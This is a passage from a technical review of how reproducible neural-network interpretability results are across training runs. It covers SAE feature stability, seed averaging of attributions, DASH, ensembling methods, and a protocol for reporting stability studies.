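The same classifier worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, it did worse than guessing until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's typical values. It then scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2.

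Activation frequency was a weak predictor here, but Peng and colleagues found that a similar measure predicted quite well which features would persist in larger SAEs, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.92 for dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 features. They counted only relatively strong activations and compared SAEs of different sizes, so the two results don't conflict.

### Making SAE features more stable

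One option is to use a different kind of SAE. The table shows some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for layer 7 of GPT-2, at similar levels of sparsity.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activations | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
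| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The older ReLU design has almost no unstable features but reconstructs the activations less accurately than TopK. HierarchicalTopK, which has to work at several levels of sparsity at once, comes closer to TopK's accuracy and has far fewer unstable features than TopK.

Another option is to combine SAEs from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled their features, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. This method requires training several SAEs, though a modest number was enough. Some features became less stable again during the further training, which suggests that less reproducible directions can still help with reconstruction.

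Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared weights when training each SAE. They kept the decoder directions at length one, so the penalty could shrink only the encoder. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature from another seed, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Among features still alive after training, the penalty raised the shared proportion from under 2% to about 35%.

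But the penalty also killed about 90% of the features. In one comparison, 1,699 features were alive with the penalty and 16,384 without it. Applying the percentages to these counts gives at most about 330 shared features without the penalty and about 600 with it, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test this by training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features.

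Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues found that about 64% of features were stable at the same layer of the same language model. This may be partly because their SAEs had half as many features and received identical data in the same order. Training length can also matter a lot. In their experiment, the stable share of the features they could classify rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. A penalty might help less if the SAEs were already well trained.

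### A stable feature may not be one the network uses

An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, including any information in them that doesn't affect the output. Suppose a hidden layer holds two independent quantities, $a$ and $b$, and the output is $a$. A good SAE will find a direction for each, whatever the seed. The feature for $b$ is therefore stable, but removing it wouldn't change the output.

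Researchers can test whether a network uses an internal feature by changing the feature and observing the output. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from GPT-2, which provides this kind of evidence for groups of features but not for each feature. A stable group can have a large effect on the output even if some of its features have none. Lim and colleagues used activation correlations to show that matched features respond to the same words, but they note that this doesn't establish that the features play the same causal role.

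Jedryszek and Crook tested single features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text. A language model then judged whether the text had become more related to the concept in the feature's description. Steering succeeded in 6.3% of trials with the ordinary SAE and 13.0% with the more stable, regularised one. These figures exclude features without a valid description. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, but only 185 of the 300 from the regularised SAE did. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the regularised SAE's success rate to 8.0%, and chance could explain the difference between that and 6.3%.

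A trial can fail even if the network uses the feature, because the description may be wrong or the added direction too weak. But 87% of trials failed even for the regularised SAE's features with valid descriptions, so reproducibility and a plausible description are not enough to predict what a feature does.

The 15 features that Venhoff and colleagues used in their work on reasoning were highly stable, but they served only to identify kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. The researchers trained separate directions to make a model perform such a step, because the directions that explain the most variation in a network's activations are not necessarily the ones that affect its behaviour.

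## What makes the important features more reproducible?

The most direct method is to train several networks and average their attributions. Other methods change the model so that retraining affects it less, or report only the parts of a ranking that stay the same after retraining.

### Averaging over independently trained networks

Each network's attribution map for an image consists of a part that all runs share and a deviation of its own. If the networks are independent, averaging $n$ maps keeps the shared part and shrinks the deviations by a factor of $\sqrt n$:

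$$\mathrm{SNR}_n = \sqrt n\;\mathrm{SNR}_1.$$

Woerl and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59 for the input gradients of ResNet18 networks on Imagenette. Raising the ratio to 3 requires averaging the gradients of 26 networks, since $(3/0.59)^2 = 25.9$. The last column of the table gives the expected cosine similarity between two averages, each taken over a separate set of networks.

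| Networks averaged | Signal-to-noise ratio | Similarity of two such averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.78 |
| 26 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 0.97 |

These numbers are slightly optimistic because the 0.59 comes from 30 networks, whose average map still contains some noise. Subtracting that noise lowers the ratio to 0.56 and raises the requirement to 29 networks. The correction matters much more when the signal is weak. For SHAP on CIFAR-10, where the lowest measured ratio was 0.252, the estimate rises from 142 networks to about 300.

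The square-root law assumes that the networks are independent draws from the same training procedure and that their scores have finite variance. It applies only to differences between the networks. If they all start from one pretrained checkpoint, the checkpoint influences every map, and averaging the maps doesn't remove that influence. The same is true of the training data and, as Woerl and colleagues point out, of the architecture and training settings.

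A signed average of a feature's scores across networks describes its typical effect on the output, but positive and negative scores can cancel. Averaging the absolute scores instead measures how strongly a typical network uses the feature.

### DASH and plain seed averaging

DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) is an elaborate form of averaging that Caraker and colleagues proposed in their March 2026 paper on first-mover bias. It has five stages:

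1. Train 200 boosted-tree models with random settings. Each tree sees only 10–50% of the features, which forces different models to use different members of a correlated group.
2. Keep the models whose validation score is close to the best one.
3. Select up to 30 that use different features, starting with the most accurate model and repeatedly adding the one least like those already selected.
4. Average the selected models' SHAP values.
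5. Flag features whose SHAP values vary a lot between models relative to their importance.

Plain seed averaging is much simpler: it trains 30 models with the same settings and different seeds, then averages their SHAP values. Caraker and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with 50 features in ten correlated groups. They ran each method 20 times, with fresh data each time, and measured stability as the average Spearman correlation between the feature rankings. The table shows the results for a correlation of 0.9 within groups.

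| Method | Linear target | Nonlinear target |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.958 | 0.834 |
| One very large model | 0.938 | 0.791 |
| Plain seed averaging | 0.977 | 0.869 |
| DASH | 0.977 | 0.873 |

DASH was no more stable than seed averaging on the linear target and hardly more stable on the nonlinear one. Replacing its third stage with random selection gave a stability of 0.976 on the linear target. Caraker and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from averaging independent models, however they are chosen, and recommend plain seed averaging to anyone who only needs stability. DASH was faster (140 seconds versus 234) because it usually explained fewer models.

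The improvement looks far larger on real data, with stability on the breast-cancer dataset rising from 0.32 to 0.93. But the baseline picks the best of 200 random settings in each run, so its settings change along with the seed. Because the paper reports no seed-averaging results for its real datasets, it is unclear how much of the gain requires DASH.

Averaging models can't remove disagreement caused by different data samples. When Caraker and colleagues kept the artificial dataset fixed and changed only the model seeds, DASH's stability was 0.995, compared with 0.977 with fresh data, so most of the disagreement left after averaging came from differences between samples.

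Repeating SHAP on one model doesn't help either. In a separate test in *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues found that the flip rate among correlated features was 18.7% for single models and 18.8% when they averaged over bootstrap samples of the data being explained. Averaging over 25 models reduced it to 3.7%.

All of these tests used boosted trees. The DASH software accepts attributions from other kinds of model, but the March paper doesn't test it on neural networks. Seed averaging has better support for neural networks, from Woerl and colleagues' image networks and from the ensembles of small networks described below.

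### How many models does a ranking need?

As before, let $\Delta$ be the average gap by which feature A outscores B, and $\sigma$ the gap's standard deviation between runs. The average gap over $M$ independent models has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt M$, so if it follows a normal distribution, the average puts B first with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma)$. This is at most 5% when $\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma \ge 1.645$. Squaring and rearranging gives Caraker and colleagues' formula:

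$$M_{\min} = \left\lceil 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \right\rceil.$$

If $\Delta = \sigma/2$, the formula gives 10.84, which rounds up to 11 models. A single model would reverse this pair 31% of the time.

The 5% is the chance that one average puts a single pair of features in the wrong order. Two independent averages would disagree about that pair 9.5% of the time. Limiting the error to 0.5% per pair is enough to give at least a 95% chance of ordering ten such pairs correctly, but that takes 27 models instead of 11.

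A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ beforehand. Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating them from five models. If the true gap is $\sigma/2$, five models estimate it with a standard error of $0.45\sigma$. Someone whose estimate is one standard error too high would plan an ensemble of 4 models, while someone whose estimate is one standard error too low would plan one of more than 900. Five models are enough to identify pairs with a very large gap, but too few to plan an ensemble for pairs with a small one.

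The formula also fails when two features are interchangeable, because with $\Delta = 0$ no number of models is enough to rank them reliably. Averaging brings their scores closer together, but each feature remains equally likely to score slightly higher.

"Worst perimeter" and "worst area" in the breast-cancer data come close to this case. Their ratio $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, so by the formula, about 120 models are needed. The measured flip rate was 44.8% with one model, 45.2% when averaging ten, 29.8% with 25, and zero with 50. The experiment had only 50 models in total, so every ensemble of 50 was probably the same one, which would make a flip impossible. By the formula, an independent set of 50 would still reverse the order about 14% of the time.

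The paper's general advice that 25 models bring the flip rate below 1% holds only for feature pairs with a clear gap. In Taiwanese credit-card data, two monthly bill amounts with a correlation of 0.95 still had a 16% flip rate with 25 models.

The mean is not always the best average. Caraker and colleagues prove that no unbiased alternative can beat it, but their proof relies on a formula for normally distributed scores. With such scores, the median needs 57% more models to match the mean's precision, but a few networks with extreme attributions distort it less.

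### Changing the model

Someone who averages attributions can also average the networks' outputs and use this ensemble to make predictions. For input gradients, Integrated Gradients and exact SHAP, the attribution of the averaged output equals the average of the networks' attributions, because all three methods are linear in the model's output. The equality doesn't hold for Grad-CAM, which discards negative values, or for an ensemble that takes a majority vote.

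Ley and colleagues tried to get the benefit of a large ensemble from a few trained networks. They trained 1,000 small networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the initial weights, and enlarged ensembles in two ways. The local method adds random noise to the weights or biases of a trained network's first layer many times and averages the variants. The global method connects two trained networks by a curve of nearly constant loss,

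$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\omega_1 + 2t(1-t)\theta + t^2\omega_2,$$

and averages networks from points along it. Here $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the two networks' weights, and training chooses $\theta$ so that the loss stays low all the way. The combined method adds noise to networks taken from the curve.

The table shows how often two ensembles, each built from four trained networks, had the same five top features with the same signs for the same person. DeepSHAP is a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks.

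| Ensemble | Home-equity loans, SmoothGrad | Credit-card defaults, SmoothGrad | German Credit, DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 6% | 0% | 11% |
| Plain ensemble | 25% | 4% | 27% |
| Local | 43% | 7% | 32% |
| Global | 39% | 7% | 22% |
| Combined | 55% | 11% | 27% |

Plain ensembling helped in every column, and the combined method usually helped more, though not on German Credit with DeepSHAP. With input gradients on the home-equity data, a plain ensemble needed 12 trained networks to reach about 40%, while the combined method needed two. The combined method saves training time but not prediction time, because the ensemble still has to run all the variants.

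Part of the gain comes from smoothing the function, which can reduce accuracy. Ley and colleagues found that adding more weight noise could keep raising agreement even as accuracy fell, so they limited the accuracy loss to one percentage point. Every network also saw the training examples in the same order, which makes the experiment an easier test than ordinary retraining.

Black and colleagues' selective ensembles take a vote among their networks and abstain unless the leading class is ahead by more than chance would explain. At a 5% significance level, a 9–1 vote among ten networks is enough (p = 0.02), but an 8–2 vote isn't (p = 0.11). Abstaining removes the inputs whose predicted class depends most on the seed, but it doesn't guarantee that the networks rely on the same features for the remaining inputs.

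Madhyastha and Jain proposed a method that needs only one training run. It keeps a running average of the weights, updates it after every batch, and replaces the network's weights with the average at the end of each epoch. A variant updates the average only when the latest step was larger than usual. Neither method averages weights across seeds, which would usually fail because the fifth hidden unit in one network may have nothing to do with the fifth in another.

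Their headline figure is a 72% reduction in the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds, which doesn't measure how stable the explanations are. Accuracy can also fall as it becomes more stable. On the diabetes notes, the convolutional networks' standard deviation fell from 2.26 to 0.25 percentage points, but their average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.9%.

Madhyastha and Jain report the results for explanations separately. In one of their comparisons, the average relative entropy between two networks' attention weights fell by about 60%. More evenly spread attention would also lower this measure, even if the networks disagreed about which words were important. But the top 20% of words also overlapped more, and gradients and LIME became more consistent on the datasets where the researchers tried them.

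### Reporting less

If two features keep swapping ranks when the network is retrained, a ranking can justifiably leave their order open. The impossibility theorem implies that any ranking that is stable and faithful to all the good models must leave some pairs unordered.

The simplest way is to declare a tie. Averages are almost never exactly equal, so Caraker and colleagues use a test. They divide the average gap by its standard error,

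$$Z = \frac{|\bar\Delta|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt M},$$

and report a tie if $Z$ is below 1.96. (With only five models, 2.78 is the appropriate threshold.) A failed test doesn't prove that two features are equally important, and a study with few models will produce many ties.

A high $Z$ means that the order of the *average* scores is probably right, but a single new model may still reverse it. With 25 models, $Z = 1.96$ corresponds to $\Delta/\sigma = 0.39$, so a single model would reverse the order 35% of the time. The paper treats such pairs as stable, with a flip rate of about 2.5% or less, which conflicts with its own formula.

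A partial order keeps more information than a list with ties. It ranks one feature above another only if all the good models do. Caraker and colleagues cite Laberge and colleagues (2023) for the view that rankings over a Rashomon set are naturally of this kind. Suppose three good models give these rankings:

- Model 1: A, B, C, D
- Model 2: A, D, B, C
- Model 3: A, B, D, C

All three models rank A first and B above C, but they disagree about where D belongs. The partial order is therefore A above B above C, with D somewhere below A. A list with ties can't represent this, because tying D with both B and C would also tie B with C.

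Requiring unanimity makes the result depend on the number of runs. If a pair reverses in 1% of runs, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 runs will reverse it. A threshold such as 95% agreement is less sensitive to the number of runs, but then B can be reliably above C, and C reliably above D, without B being reliably above D.

Ranges of importance describe the same uncertainty in terms of scores. In the earlier linear example with a correlation of 0.98, either feature could take all the weight within a tolerance of 0.01 in mean squared error, but the sum of the two weights could move by only 0.1 in either direction. The data constrain the sum much more tightly than either weight, so it makes sense to report the pair as a group and give its total.

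Fisher and colleagues' method finds such ranges for linear and kernel models. Dong and Rudin (2020) plot the importance of several features at once over the Rashomon set, which can show that one feature matters more whenever another matters less. Donnelly and colleagues' *Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) repeats the calculation on resampled data, so the result reflects the choice of both sample and model.

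For deep networks, researchers can usually calculate ranges only over the networks they trained, so the lowest and highest scores move further apart as the number of runs grows. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile doesn't have this problem, which makes it easier to compare between studies.

### Does an average describe any real network?

The main objection to averaging is that an average describes a population of networks instead of an individual network. It may not fit any network in that population, as in the two-copy example.

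This objection is decisive for auditing a deployed network. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with 25 boosted-tree models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. They propose giving applicants reasons averaged across the models, with correlated income features tied where necessary, and report that this made the main reason completely stable. That result was guaranteed, because averaging over all 25 models produces only one set of reasons. But if the model that refused an applicant used only the debt ratio, a stable notice that names both income and debt ratio is still wrong about that decision.

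An auditor should therefore explain the deployed network itself, repeat the attribution if it is noisy, and check the result by changing the features in question. The same applies to audits for discrimination, where an auditor can test whether the trained network responds to a proxy for a protected attribute. Caraker and colleagues call the outcome of such an audit a coin flip when the proxy is correlated with an equally important feature, but that is true only before training, when nobody knows which of the two the network will use.

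The auditor can still use retraining to estimate how long the finding is likely to last. If half of the retrained networks rely on a different feature, the bank has to repeat the audit after every update. The bank could also deploy the whole ensemble. The averaged attributions would then describe the system that makes the decisions, at least for the linear methods above.

The objection is much weaker for scientific discovery, such as research on tumours, where the seed is only a source of error. However, a stable average can still be wrong about the tumours, because every network may share a bias from the data or the architecture. Averaging over new samples of patients and several architectures covers more possible sources of error than adding seeds does.

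An average can also mislead if the networks fall into separate groups. If 60% of networks rely on one set of genes and 40% on another, a list for each group is more informative than one averaged ranking.

### How to run and report a stability study

1. Decide whether the study is about one network or about the data. Choose the attribution method, the baseline, the similarity measure and $k$ before looking at any results.
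2. Decide which sources of variation to study, such as initial weights, data order, dropout or the training sample, and hold the others fixed. Set aside one group of test inputs that no network trains on.
3. Train at least 20 networks, and more if close pairs matter. Set the accuracy tolerance in advance and record how many networks it excludes.
4. If the attribution method involves sampling, repeat it on several of the networks to measure estimator noise.
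5. Compare all pairs of networks on the same inputs. Calculate the chance level, and base the uncertainty on networks, not pairs.
6. Check whether the networks form groups before averaging anything.
7. To test an average, divide the networks at random into two halves and compare the halves' averages. If these correlate at $r$, two averages over the full number should correlate at about $2r/(1+r)$. A correlation of 0.8 between two sets of ten thus suggests 0.89 for two sets of 20.
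8. Tie or group the features whose order remains uncertain.
9. Change the top features in the inputs and record how each network responds, to check that the scores reflect what the networks use.

The report on such a study should include:

- the architecture, any pretrained checkpoint, the training settings, and the number of networks trained and excluded
- what each seed controlled and what stayed the same in every run
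- the range of accuracy among the networks compared
- the attribution method, its baseline or background sample, the class it explained, and whether the scores are signed or absolute
- the share of test inputs in the comparison, if it left out those on which networks disagreed
- the agreement between runs, with its chance level, its uncertainty and the estimator noise
- the flip rate of every pair of features on which a conclusion depends
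- agreement for single features and for correlated groups, with the rule that defined the groups
- whether the final ranking describes one network, a deployed ensemble or an average over networks, and in the last case how much single networks differ from it
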